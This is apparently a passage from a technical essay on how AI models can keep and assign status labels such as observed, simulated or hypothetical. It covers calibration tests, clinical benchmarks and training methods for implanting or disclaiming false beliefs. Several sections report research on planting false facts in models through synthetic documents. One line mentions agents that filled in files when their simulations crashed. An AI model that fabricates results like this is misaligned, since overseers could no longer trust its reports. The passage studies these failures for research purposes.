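> The gauge at Holm Bridge read 3.1 metres on Tuesday [observed; gauge log]. In the council's flood model, Tuesday's rain on saturated ground raised the water there to 4.2 metres [simulated; run 7]. The weather service said on Wednesday that "heavy rain is likely on Friday night" [reported; bulletin 12]. If the flood gate jammed during that rain, water would enter about 200 homes [hypothetical; engineer's estimate].

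The tags deliberately repeat the labels in the wording, because either can be lost. If someone pastes the paragraph into an email and deletes the tags, readers can still tell from "in the council's flood model" and "if" which claims are simulated and which are hypothetical. A program can still read any remaining tags if a model later rewrites the sentences and drops those words.

Most writing needs far fewer tags, but here the status changes with every sentence. A page of gauge readings would need only a heading.

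The tags come from different sources. The software running the agent can fill in the gauge log and the run number. A conventional program can check the quotation against the bulletin, as INDRA does, but that confirms only what the weather service said, not whether it will rain. The word "likely" expresses the forecaster's confidence, not the writer's.

Readers can't tell from a log that a sentence is hypothetical, so its writer has to label it, but software could reject the label "observed" on any sentence that has no logged reading attached. This check wouldn't catch a writer who attached an irrelevant reading, but it would prevent the simplest way of mislabeling a supposition as an observation.

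### Claims of mixed status

Suppose the council's engineers fit their flood model to ten years of gauge readings, run it with the weather service's predicted rainfall and conclude that the river will peak at about 3.9 metres on Saturday. The gauge readings are observed, the model's settings are inferred from them, the rainfall is a reported forecast, and the 3.9-metre peak is simulated.

"Observed" would be a status upgrade, however much data went into the model. "Simulated" is right for the model's output but not for the engineers' conclusion, which is about the real river. The best label for a forecast like this is "inferred", followed by what it depends on:

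> We expect the river to peak at about 3.9 metres on Saturday [inferred; run 8 of the flood model, fitted to ten years of gauge readings, with rainfall from bulletin 12].

PAGR would class the forecast as a hypothesis, because it doesn't follow from the data by strict rules, but its algebra can still show what the forecast depends on. If m₁ stands for the fitted model and b for the bulletin, the forecast's record is m₁b, and it loses its support if either is wrong. If a second team runs a different model, m₂, with the same bulletin and also gets 3.9, the combined record is m₁b + m₂b, or b(m₁ + m₂). The forecast then keeps its support if one model is wrong, but not if the bulletin is wrong. Tagging both results "inferred" would hide this, so the list of ingredients is worth the extra length.

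Most measurements involve some modelling. Many river gauges, for instance, measure water pressure and calculate the height from it. Labelling every claim by its least direct part would therefore be simpler but go too far. A more useful test is whether the number would have been different if the river had been different that day. A working gauge's reading passes this test, but the forecast fails because the engineers calculated it before Saturday. The reanalysis in the climate incident described by Kuznetsov and colleagues passes only in part, so its label should mention both the observations and the model.

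The status of a question can change once the event it concerns happens. Vitali and Pasqual call moving a supposition into the accepted facts "settling", and they keep the original supposition on record. Forecasts should be kept in the same way. If the forecast for Saturday was 3.9 metres and the gauge reads 3.7, the agent should store the reading as a new observed claim beside the forecast. Replacing 3.9 with 3.7 would destroy the evidence of how accurate the model was.

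## How to test whether status labels are accurate and calibrated

A label such as "observed" can be wrong. To measure how often a model mislabels claims, a tester needs claims whose status is known for certain, and the simplest way to get them is to write the documents from scratch. The tester can then compare the model's labels with the correct ones. The share of correct labels doesn't show how sure the model was or which mistakes it made.

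### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it labels "observed" with 90% confidence, about 90% should actually be observed. If it labels 200 claims this way and only 150 are observed, it is right 75% of the time and is overconfident. A tester has to check each label separately, since a model could be well calibrated on "reported" and overconfident on "observed".

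The multi-class Brier score grades the probabilities themselves. For each claim, the model divides 100% among the five statuses, and the score is

B = Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the model gave to status k, and oₖ is 1 for the right status and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong status scores 2.

Take the sentence "Chlorine fell below the legal minimum after four hours", which came from a run of the water plant's simulator. Suppose a model thinks it is probably a measurement from the plant itself:

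| Status | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The score is 0.86. If the chlorine really had fallen at the plant, the same probabilities would have scored 0.26. The tester averages these scores over all the claims, and a lower average is better.

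A model can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 70% likely to be observed and 30% likely to be simulated. A model that gives those probabilities has an expected score of 0.42. One that gives "observed" 100% scores 0 in 70% of cases and 2 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.6.

The Brier score also penalizes a model that is calibrated but useless. If 60% of the claims in a set are observed and the rest are simulated, a model could give every claim a 60% chance of being observed without reading any of them. Its calibration would be perfect, but its average score would be 0.48, while a careful reader might score 0.

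Some models, such as the open ones that Mason and Anand tested, are bad at stating probabilities. The tester can instead have such a model label each claim many times and use the share of runs in which it chose each status as the probability of that status.

### Two models with the same accuracy

The Brier score treats mistakes in both directions alike, but people who act on the labels will usually care which kind of mistake the model made. A model that gives a 90% probability that a simulated death was real gets the same score as one that gives a 90% probability that a real death was simulated.

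In a hypothetical test of 100 claims, 60 are observed and 40 are simulated or hypothetical. Model A wrongly marks 10 of the 40 as observed, and Model B wrongly marks 10 of the 60 as hypothetical. These figures are invented, as is the assumption that a status upgrade (Model A's error) does five times as much harm as the opposite error.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
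| Simulated or hypothetical claims upgraded to observed | 25% | 0% |
| Observed claims downgraded | 0% | 17% |
| Total cost | 50 | 10 |

The models would look equally good in a report that gave only accuracy, but someone who trusted model A would believe that ten events happened when they didn't.

The penalties for wrong labels also determine how sure a model should be before it labels a claim "observed". If p is the probability that the claim is observed, that label has an expected penalty of 5 × (1 − p), and any lower label has an expected penalty of p. "Observed" has the lower expected penalty only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. This rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, because an overconfident model would pass the threshold too often.

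The right ratio depends on how the labels will be used. An emergency control room manager would probably prefer model A, because dismissing a real flood as an exercise could be far worse than sending a crew out for nothing. With the five-to-one ratio reversed, A's weighted errors come to 10 and B's to 50. A tester should therefore publish both error rates and let readers apply their own weights.

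### Clinical assertion classes

Medicine has long had a kind of status label, because hospital software has to distinguish diseases a patient has from those a doctor only mentions. In the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition, entrants' programs received medical problems already picked out from patient records and had to put each one into one of six classes. The table gives F-scores, which combine the share of a class's members that a program finds with how often it is right when it uses that label, and a perfect score is 1.

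| Class | What the record conveys | MITRE's 2010 entry | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient has the problem | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Absent | The patient doesn't have it | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Possible | The patient may have it | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Hypothetical | The patient may develop it | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Conditional | It occurs only in certain circumstances | 0.42 | – | – |
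| Someone else's | A relative has it, for example | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The 2010 figures come from *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, by Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, which describes the entry from MITRE, an American research organisation. MITRE's program classified 93.4% of the problems correctly, but 70% of the problems were present, so a program that always answered "present" would have been 70% accurate. MITRE's program marked 383 of the 883 possible problems as present, along with 75 of the 717 hypothetical ones. It behaved much more like model A than model B, since across the possible, hypothetical and conditional classes it wrongly answered "present" 570 times and made the opposite mistake only 142 times.

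The scores for the two language models come from *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o did much worse on hypothetical problems than on present ones, while a far smaller model trained on the task did well on both. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells software for this purpose. They also disguised the medical terms before sending the records to GPT-4o, to comply with the data licence, and this may have made its task harder. The comparison with 2010 is rough because the test sets differ in size and the researchers merged "conditional" with "hypothetical" or left it out. GPT-4o is also now several generations old.

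A program can score well on "hypothetical" without being able to recognise a supposition. MITRE's program had no component for identifying which words a hypothetical phrase applied to. About 70% of the hypothetical problems it got right were in sections headed as instructions or medication, and Clark and colleagues believe this explains its good score. A prescription for a painkiller "as needed for pain" mentions pain that the patient may never have, so the section heading alone is a good clue. The heading would not help with a supposition in the middle of an ordinary report.

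The words that determine a clinical label are usually close to the problem being labeled. Kocaman and colleagues found that 95% of the relevant words were within 9 words before the problem or 15 words after it. Their fine-tuned model did better with only two sentences on either side of the problem than with the whole document. But a model that sees only nearby text can't use a "suppose" at the top of a page to label a claim much further down. MITRE's program missed eight hypothetical problems because the word that marked them as hypothetical was on the previous line.

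Even a perfect score on the hypothetical class would be little evidence that a model can label thought experiments correctly. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark that gives the same task to language models, defines hypothetical problems as ones "the note asserts the patient may develop", meaning possible future problems in a real patient. The scheme has no class for a patient invented for a lecture or for a result from a simulator.

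The scheme also allows only one label, even when two apply. "No strokes in other family members" is about someone else and reports an absence. The competition's rules gave priority to "someone else's", so the correct label doesn't record that the relatives had no strokes. MITRE's program labeled eight cases like this "absent" and lost a point each time, although the label was true.

A status label can be too rare to test. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a program that labels problems in hospital records used the label "hypothetical" for only three of roughly 3,900 mentions. Its perfect F-score on that label was based on just four checked mentions. A program that was right half the time would get all four right about once in sixteen attempts.

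### Recognising a status and preserving it

A model can label the status of claims correctly in a test but fail to preserve it when it writes. *Possible or Definite?* tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could sort diagnoses in 500 short extracts from clinical records into five levels, from definitely absent to something to check. The model chose the right level 78% of the time, but its summaries for clinicians preserved the level of fewer than half the diagnoses they mentioned. When it rewrote records for patients, the figure was 39%.

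The comparison isn't exact, because the 500 extracts contained equal numbers from each level and the full records didn't. Some of the loss may also come from mistakes in the benchmark. A program picked out the diagnoses and the words qualifying them, and two reviewers found it right in 82% of the cases they checked. But the difference is large enough to show that a labelling test can't replace a writing test.

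General measures of quality can't replace a specific test of status labels. A standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning scored the outputs at about 82% in every condition, whether or not the researchers had told the models to preserve uncertainty. This makes sense, because "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" are very similar texts.

### Whether uncertainty words track confidence

A word that expresses doubt, such as "perhaps", can be informative even if a model uses it differently from people, as long as the model uses it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

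Researchers have measured a model's confidence by asking it the same question several more times. If its first answer is "I think the bridge opened in 1932" and two of ten further answers contradict this, its confidence in that sentence is 0.8. The average over all sentences containing "I think" is the confidence that the phrase expresses for that model on that set of questions.

These averages were fairly stable within one set of questions. When they were used to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so a reader couldn't learn much from whether a model wrote "probably" or "I think".

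Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but largely because they were more confident in sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. The correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though it didn't change for one small Qwen model. For several of these models, the useful information was mostly whether a sentence had a hedge, rather than which hedge it had.

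Liu and Cohan measured whether words match a model's confidence, not whether the model is right. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times would count as fully confident. The method also fails for invented events. If a planner asks for the same pandemic scenario ten times, the model will probably invent ten different death tolls. Because these contradict each other, the model's measured confidence in any of them would be close to zero, even though there is no fact for it to be unsure about.

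Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, proposed a measure of rhetoric that exceeds its evidence. It is

D = r × h ÷ (g + 1)

where r is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, such as rhetorical questions. The letter h stands for empty gestures of doubt per sentence, such as remarking that an issue is complex, and g for words that express real doubt or point to evidence. A text of 100 sentences with 20 devices, 10 empty gestures and 25 genuine markers scores 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.016.

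Essays by experts averaged 0.009, essays by other people 0.012 and essays by four recent models 0.017, with 75 texts in each group. A language model can do the counting, so the measure takes little effort to apply. However, Bakhshi didn't systematically check the model's counts against those of human annotators.

The measure is also poorly suited to finding status upgrades. It multiplies by the number of empty gestures, so a text with no empty gestures scores 0, however overblown it is. The viral tweet about the drone would probably have scored 0. The formula also doesn't compare the text with its evidence, so a thought experiment and a false report of the same event would get identical scores if both were in plain prose.

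### Checklists and graders

Checklists for automatic graders come closer to testing status directly. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Six are about certainty, including one on whether the summary turns a "hypothesis, preliminary finding, or speculative idea" into an established fact. A question from another group is whether the summary describes something as having happened when the source presents it only as a plan, proposal or speculation. That question would apply to many thought experiments, but none of the 30 mentions simulations.

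A model scores a summary from 1 to 10 on every question. The software averages the six scores in each of five groups, and a small neural network turns the five averages into one verdict. On news summaries in eight languages other than English, one version of the system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) of 75%.

Averaging makes an upgrade hard to find. If the score for one question drops by nine points and the others stay the same, the group's average drops by only 1.5. Sheth and colleagues compared the final verdicts with human judgments but not the answers to individual questions, so nobody knows how well a model answers the questions about certainty. A tester could use only those questions, but would first have to check the model's answers against people's.

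OpenAI's Model Spec Evals instead measure how well models follow the whole Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe describe 596 short conversations that test 225 points in the Spec. Each conversation comes with a note explaining what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI has released newer models since.

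The suite has fewer than three conversations per point, which is too few to measure how often a model breaks any one rule. The Spec has no general rule about marking claims as simulated or hypothetical, so probably few of the conversations, if any, test this. They are everyday text conversations, without long documents to summarise or tools to use. Pass-or-fail scoring also hides severity, since a harmless slip and an invented disaster would each count as one failure.

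OpenAI's method for checking its grading notes is worth copying. The researchers wrote sample replies, had people mark them as compliant or not, and then checked whether the grader using the notes gave the same verdicts. A tester could do the same with a note such as "A good summary makes clear that the attack was part of a scenario".

### A matched-document test

The most direct way to test for lost frames is to give a model documents that differ only in status. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used a similar design for doubtful diagnoses. They made two versions of a patient's record. A model rephrased the same passage in both, but in one it also added a diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility. Another model then summarised each version. The versions were otherwise identical, so any systematic difference between the summaries had to come from the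 added diagnosis.

In the main experiment, the added diagnosis carried over into 25% of the summaries when it often accompanied the patient's main illness, and into 16% when it rarely did. The models almost always kept it as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of pairs. Standard quality scores didn't reveal this carryover.

The 0.6% is far lower than the rate in *Possible or Definite?*, in which models turned about 40% of the diagnoses they mentioned into definite ones. Only part of the gap arises because the 0.6% is a share of all pairs, including those whose summaries left the diagnosis out. The teams also used different models and records. To score the summaries, one team looked for particular words of doubt near the diagnosis, while the other had a model read them. Nobody has tested which difference matters most. A test of thought experiments should therefore measure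 what a reader ends up believing, as well as which words are missing.

Such a test could start with a short story about an invented port:

> At 02:00 the crane's control software stopped responding. The night supervisor restarted it twice. By 04:00 a container had fallen onto the quay, and two workers were in hospital.

The tester writes three opening lines and leaves the rest unchanged:

- Observed: "Incident log, Pier 6, 9 May."
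- Simulated: "Simulator log, Pier 6, 9 May."
- Hypothetical: "Imagine this at Pier 6, 9 May."

The openings should be about equally long. In the clinical study, a second model seemed to produce less carry-over, but it also wrote shorter additions, and the difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared additions of similar length. The port has to be fictional so that neither the model nor the reader can rely on prior knowledge of the accident.

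A model summarises each version without any instruction about status. A reader who sees only the summary then answers the question "Did a container fall onto the quay at Pier 6?" The possible answers are that it really fell, that it fell in a simulation, that someone imagined it, and that the summary doesn't make clear which. Readers could also give a probability for each of the first three answers, so that the tester can calculate a Brier score. If the summary leaves the accident out, the tester should count that separately, because an omission leads nobody to believe in the accident.

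The test needs the observed version. Without it, a model that began every summary with "In a hypothetical scenario" would look perfect, because it would never present a thought experiment as a real event. Another group of readers should see the full documents for comparison. If 12 of 100 readers take the imagined accident for a real one after reading a summary, and 2 of 100 do so after reading the whole document, the summaries account for about 10 of the 12 mistakes and the original wording for the other 2.

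People are the best readers for this test. They agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, but they may agree more about whether it describes a real event. A language model would cost less, and the tester could check its answers against people's on a sample. In the clinical study, a doctor reviewed 24 pairs and agreed with the model on 22 about whether the diagnosis had carried over. The doctor also judged that only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were unsupported by the record, so it's worth having someone check the test documents too.

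The tester can then vary the conditions that seem most likely to matter:

- **Distance.** Put no text, 500 words or 3,000 words of background between the opening line and the accident. To keep the total length the same, move the rest of the background to the end.
- **Plausibility.** Compare frozen crane software with software that drops containers on anyone who tries to switch it off. Nothing in the frozen-software story suggests that it's invented, so a model that has missed the opening line is more likely to report it as real. The stranger story may cause the opposite error in its observed version.
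- **Rewrites.** Ask the reader after one, three and five rounds, with each summary based on the one before. Liu and colleagues left repeated rounds for future work.

Three statuses, three distances, two levels of plausibility and three numbers of rewrites make 54 combinations. Fifty stories for each combination would require 2,700 judgments, which is manageable.

Fifty stories are enough to reveal a common failure but not to rule out a rare one. If none of the 50 summaries upgrades the accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 summaries with no upgrades.

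## How models could be trained to keep and assign status labels

A model can lose a claim's status label during training or when writing. A model trained on a document marked as fiction may later state the document's claims as fact, and one asked to summarise a planning scenario may leave out the word "scenario". These problems need different training. Models easily interpret a disclaimer on a document in the prompt, but after training on thousands of documents with similar disclaimers, they can still treat the documents' claims as true.

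### Why training can teach a claim without its label

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes how Mayne and colleagues trained models on about 10,000 invented documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Text before and after each document said that none of it had happened, but the models still treated his win as fact. Mayne and colleagues call this Negation Neglect. It also affects behaviour. Models trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden reproduced it almost as often as models trained on the examples without the label.

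The usual training method rewards a model only for predicting text. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the word at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the earlier words. Suppose a 60-word warning accompanies a 600-word story. The story supplies ten times as many terms in the sum, and a model that has stored "Sheeran won" can predict some of them better. The warnings resemble one another, so the model can soon predict them without connecting them to Sheeran. Nothing in the sum measures whether the model could later say that the race result was invented.

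Penman offers the difference in length only as a possible cause. Mayne and colleagues found that a model can reach a state in which it respects the warnings, but that further training moves it out of that state.

Models also treat claims learned this way differently from suppositions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents containing false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They also prompted a copy without this training to pretend that the claims were true. The prompted copy did well on ordinary questions, but its answers changed much more than the trained model's when the researchers told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Plausible claims survived scrutiny best, while claims that contradicted basic science were fragile. This is a problem for planning scenarios, because their writers try to make them plausible.

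### Labels that change what a model learns

Earlier experiments show that a model can learn to treat text differently depending on its label. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that linked a made-up name, such as "xyz", to a famous person, such as Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two random strings as a tag. The training data also contained questions and answers about the made-up names, which always agreed with the definitions that had one tag and never with those that had the other.

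The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions. It learned more from those with the reliable tag, although nothing in this second round rewarded it for that. The effect was small but consistent, and it was larger in bigger models. But when asked directly whom a made-up name stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers don't know why.

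The tags probably worked because they helped the model predict the answers elsewhere in its training data. The disclaimers on the Sheeran documents helped it predict almost nothing else. The labels in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also helped with prediction, because each training document followed a tag containing the false fact that the document relied on. The trained model tended to believe other false facts that appeared in such a tag, especially when it had been trained on more facts. On some tests, this worked almost as well as training the model on each fact separately. The aim was to increase belief, but similar training might teach a model to use a tag that means "suppose".

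Where the label appears in the training text matters too. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a 1.1-billion-parameter model to name the document behind each fact it had learned. They wrote 100,000 documents about invented people, gave each document an ID, and used half of them to teach the model to cite. On the other half, the model cited poorly when the ID had appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. When the ID followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.

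Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a single ID becomes attached to the document as a whole and not to each fact in it. If so, one line reading "This is a scenario" may also fail to attach to each fact. Repeating a status label might work less well than repeating an ID, because a disclaimer contradicts the sentence before it and an ID doesn't. Repeating the ID also made the training text about 80% longer. A version with less added text put the ID once at the end and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

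### Epistemic Goggles

Penman's own method, Goggles, leaves the documents unlabelled and changes how the model learns from them. In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient, the direction and size of the weight changes that would make a document easier to predict. Goggles uses a set of small networks to adjust this gradient before the weights change.

Penman tested it on Qwen3-8B with a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. At each point where the adapter is attached, the model calculates

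h = W₀x + BAx

where x is the input, W₀ holds the fixed weights, and A and B hold the trainable ones. For every word of a document, the Goggles module there takes in three things:

- the input x, which reflects what the model is reading
- the gradient arriving at the adapter's output, which reflects what training is about to teach
- the adapter's own output BAx, which reflects what it has already learned

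It uses these to calculate a correction r, averaged over the words of the document. The training software then updates A and B using g + r instead of the ordinary gradient g. After training, the developer removes the Goggles and keeps an ordinary adapter.

The module has to learn which corrections to make:

1. A teacher, which is the original model with the document in its prompt and a note saying that it is fiction, answers questions about the document.
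2. A student learns from the same document through the Goggles, without the note, and then faces the same questions.
3. The software measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the teacher's, and adjusts the Goggles to reduce the difference. It also compares the student with the original model on unrelated questions, so that the module doesn't learn to make everything seem fictional.

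Penman repeated this with about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, plus four of Mayne and colleagues' six sets. It took 12 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. The finished module works on new documents without a teacher.

The table shows how often models treated an invented claim as false after training on it. The Sheeran test and the test about an invented dentist each used about 10,000 documents from Mayne and colleagues' two remaining sets. The last two columns cover 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects, with a short training run for each.

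| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with disclaimers | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | – | – |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, named source | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Disclaimers worked no better than leaving the documents unlabelled. Penman's summary gives overall figures of about 9% for disclaimers and 91% for Goggles, although the four results for the "fictional" version average 88%.

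In-context distillation did at least as well as the "fictional" Goggles on both tests where Penman tried it. This method trains the model on the documents while also training it to match a teacher that knows they are fiction. But every new subject needs its own questions and teacher's answers, which meant about 1,000 more questions for the 74 subjects in the last two columns. The case for Goggles is therefore that developers can reuse it with little extra work.

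According to the teacher's note in the "named source" version, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents to test whether models would repeat false claims. In the dentist test, where every question invoked the claim, the trained model cited this source in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim. In the Sheeran test, which mixed question types, it did so in 10%. It cited the source almost every time a question was about whether the content was real and never on neutral questions, which is close to ideal behaviour for a status marker.

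But the source was also planted, so the model was reliably repeating whatever provenance Penman had chosen. A developer who applied the "fictional" Goggles to a real incident report could presumably teach a model that the incident never happened.

A planning scenario also contains true facts, such as the hospital's 40 ventilators, which a model shouldn't learn to doubt. Penman checked for such doubt by asking about real-world facts related to the invented subjects. Answers changed by 0.7 percentage points after training with the "fictional" Goggles and 3.3 points with the named source, compared with 0.3 points after ordinary training.

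The grades in the last two columns of the table are less reliable, because Qwen3-8B, the model that Penman had trained, graded those answers. GPT-5.5 graded the Sheeran and dentist answers, using separate instructions for each question. Grading with a general instruction had missed indirect signs of belief, such as listing Sheeran among the medallists without saying that he won.

Penman has tried Goggles only on adapters for this one fairly small model. Each new frame or model needs its own module, and the model doesn't adopt the frame if the developer trains at a lower learning rate than the module was built for. Both frames also presented the content as false. To preserve what a simulation or thought experiment establishes, the teacher would have to give answers like "in the simulator, yes" or "only if the gate jammed", which Penman didn't test.

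### What else starts to seem real

Training a model on fiction can also change its beliefs about things the fiction never mentions. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They train models on invented documents to study how false beliefs affect behaviour, so they want the model to believe in the companies and people those documents describe, but not to start believing in unrelated fictional characters such as Harry Potter.

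They therefore measured belief separately for the invented things in the documents, real things such as penicillin, well-known fictional things, and made-up names that appear nowhere, such as "tavoxidine". For each name, they asked the model whether it was real or fictional and recorded the probability the model gave to "real". The table gives results for Qwen3-14B. "Trained directly" means the model was trained on the documents after it had become a finished assistant.

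| | Before training | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' inventions | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Belief in Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Belief in the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner* | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Gap between real and fictional things | 85 points | 39 points | 63 points |
| Gap between real and made-up things | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |

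Grafting reduces the damage by teaching the documents to an earlier version of the model, before it has learned to act as an assistant. The researchers then add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

grafted model = finished assistant + (early model after the documents − early model before them)

The grafted model treated the documents as true just as firmly but kept more of the distinction between real and unreal things. A second measurement, based on the model's hidden states, also favoured grafting, but it suggested that the gap between real and made-up things had narrowed mostly because real things seemed less real, rather than because made-up things seemed more real. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach scored 42.5 out of 100 after grafting, compared with 74.6 after direct training.

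Putting a tag at the start of every document also limited the damage. With direct training, the tag cut the model's belief in fictional things from 52% to 26% and in made-up ones from 59% to 28%, but it weakened the intended behaviour. Slocum and colleagues used the same kind of tag and found that the model still believed the documents' main claims. So this kind of tag can limit how far a fiction spreads without teaching the model that it is fiction.

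Anyone who trains a model to recognise scenarios should also measure these groups separately. A model that correctly rejects the Sheeran story could also have learned to reject claims about every unfamiliar athlete, and questions about Sheeran alone wouldn't reveal that.

### A recipe for training models to label claims

None of these methods teaches a model to label the claims it writes. A plausible recipe for that has three parts:

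1. Build sets of matched tasks that differ only in a claim's status.
2. Take the correct labels from the log of what the software did, and train the model on examples that use them.
3. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward. Reward it for completing the task and for giving accurate probabilities for each status.

Suppose an agent has to report the water level at Holm Bridge, and the number 3.17 reaches it in a different way each time.

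| What happened | What the agent should write |
|---|---|
| The river gauge returned 3.17 | The gauge read 3.17 metres [observed] |
| The flood model returned 3.17 | In the flood model, the river reached 3.17 metres [simulated] |
| A bulletin gave the level as 3.17 | The weather service reported a level of 3.17 metres [reported] |
| The user wrote "Suppose it reaches 3.17" | If the river reached 3.17 metres, … [hypothetical] |
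| The gauge didn't respond | The gauge didn't respond, so there is no reading |

The agent can't work out the label from the number, because the number is the same in every case. If the number is unusual, like 3.17, software can easily match the agent's sentence to an entry in the log. Logs can supply the labels for the gauge and the flood model, but the person who writes the tasks has to label suppositions and inferences.

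The failed reading should count as a success if the agent reports it honestly. If the agent were rewarded only for returning a number, training would put it under the same pressure as the physics agents that filled in files when their simulations crashed.

Some evidence supports the supervised step. A small model trained on labelled hospital records sorted medical problems by status better than GPT-4o did, and other small models learned to catch speculation rewritten as fact. These models labelled text they had not written, which is easier to check than a report the model writes itself.

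### Rewarding accurate labels

The nearest tested method for the last part of the recipe is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer a question and state its confidence q, from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

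If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

This wouldn't work with every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalties. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

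Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
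| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. When told to analyse its uncertainty, the model trained only on right answers still had a calibration error of 0.34, down from 0.37, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

For status labels, the reward for one claim could be

R = T − Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²

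where T is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum is the Brier score over the five statuses. If the agent reports a flood-model result and gives "simulated" 90% and "observed" 10%, it earns 0.98. With those probabilities reversed, it earns −0.62. For a report with several claims, the software would average the Brier scores.

Status upgrades usually do more harm than other labelling errors, but multiplying their penalty during training would distort the model's probabilities. If errors were penalized five times as heavily whenever a claim wasn't observed, a model that was 90% sure a claim was observed would score best by stating 64%. It's better to train with the plain score and apply the five-to-one ratio afterwards, when choosing which label to show.

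Most of this recipe is untested. RLCR scored a model's confidence in a single answer of its own, which is different from judging where a claim came from. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to distributions over several answers, which is closer to scoring five statuses. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Nobody appears to have trained a model on matched tasks with status labels from logs, or combined such labels with a calibration reward. It's also unknown whether a model trained to give accurate probabilities would mark simulated claims in its reports with phrases like "in the flood model".

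Starting the recipe with written examples may also make the model worse at other work. In a version of RLCR for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 written examples. This improved calibration, but accuracy on unrelated tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. A developer who uses the recipe should therefore check for this.

### Labelling everything "uncertain"

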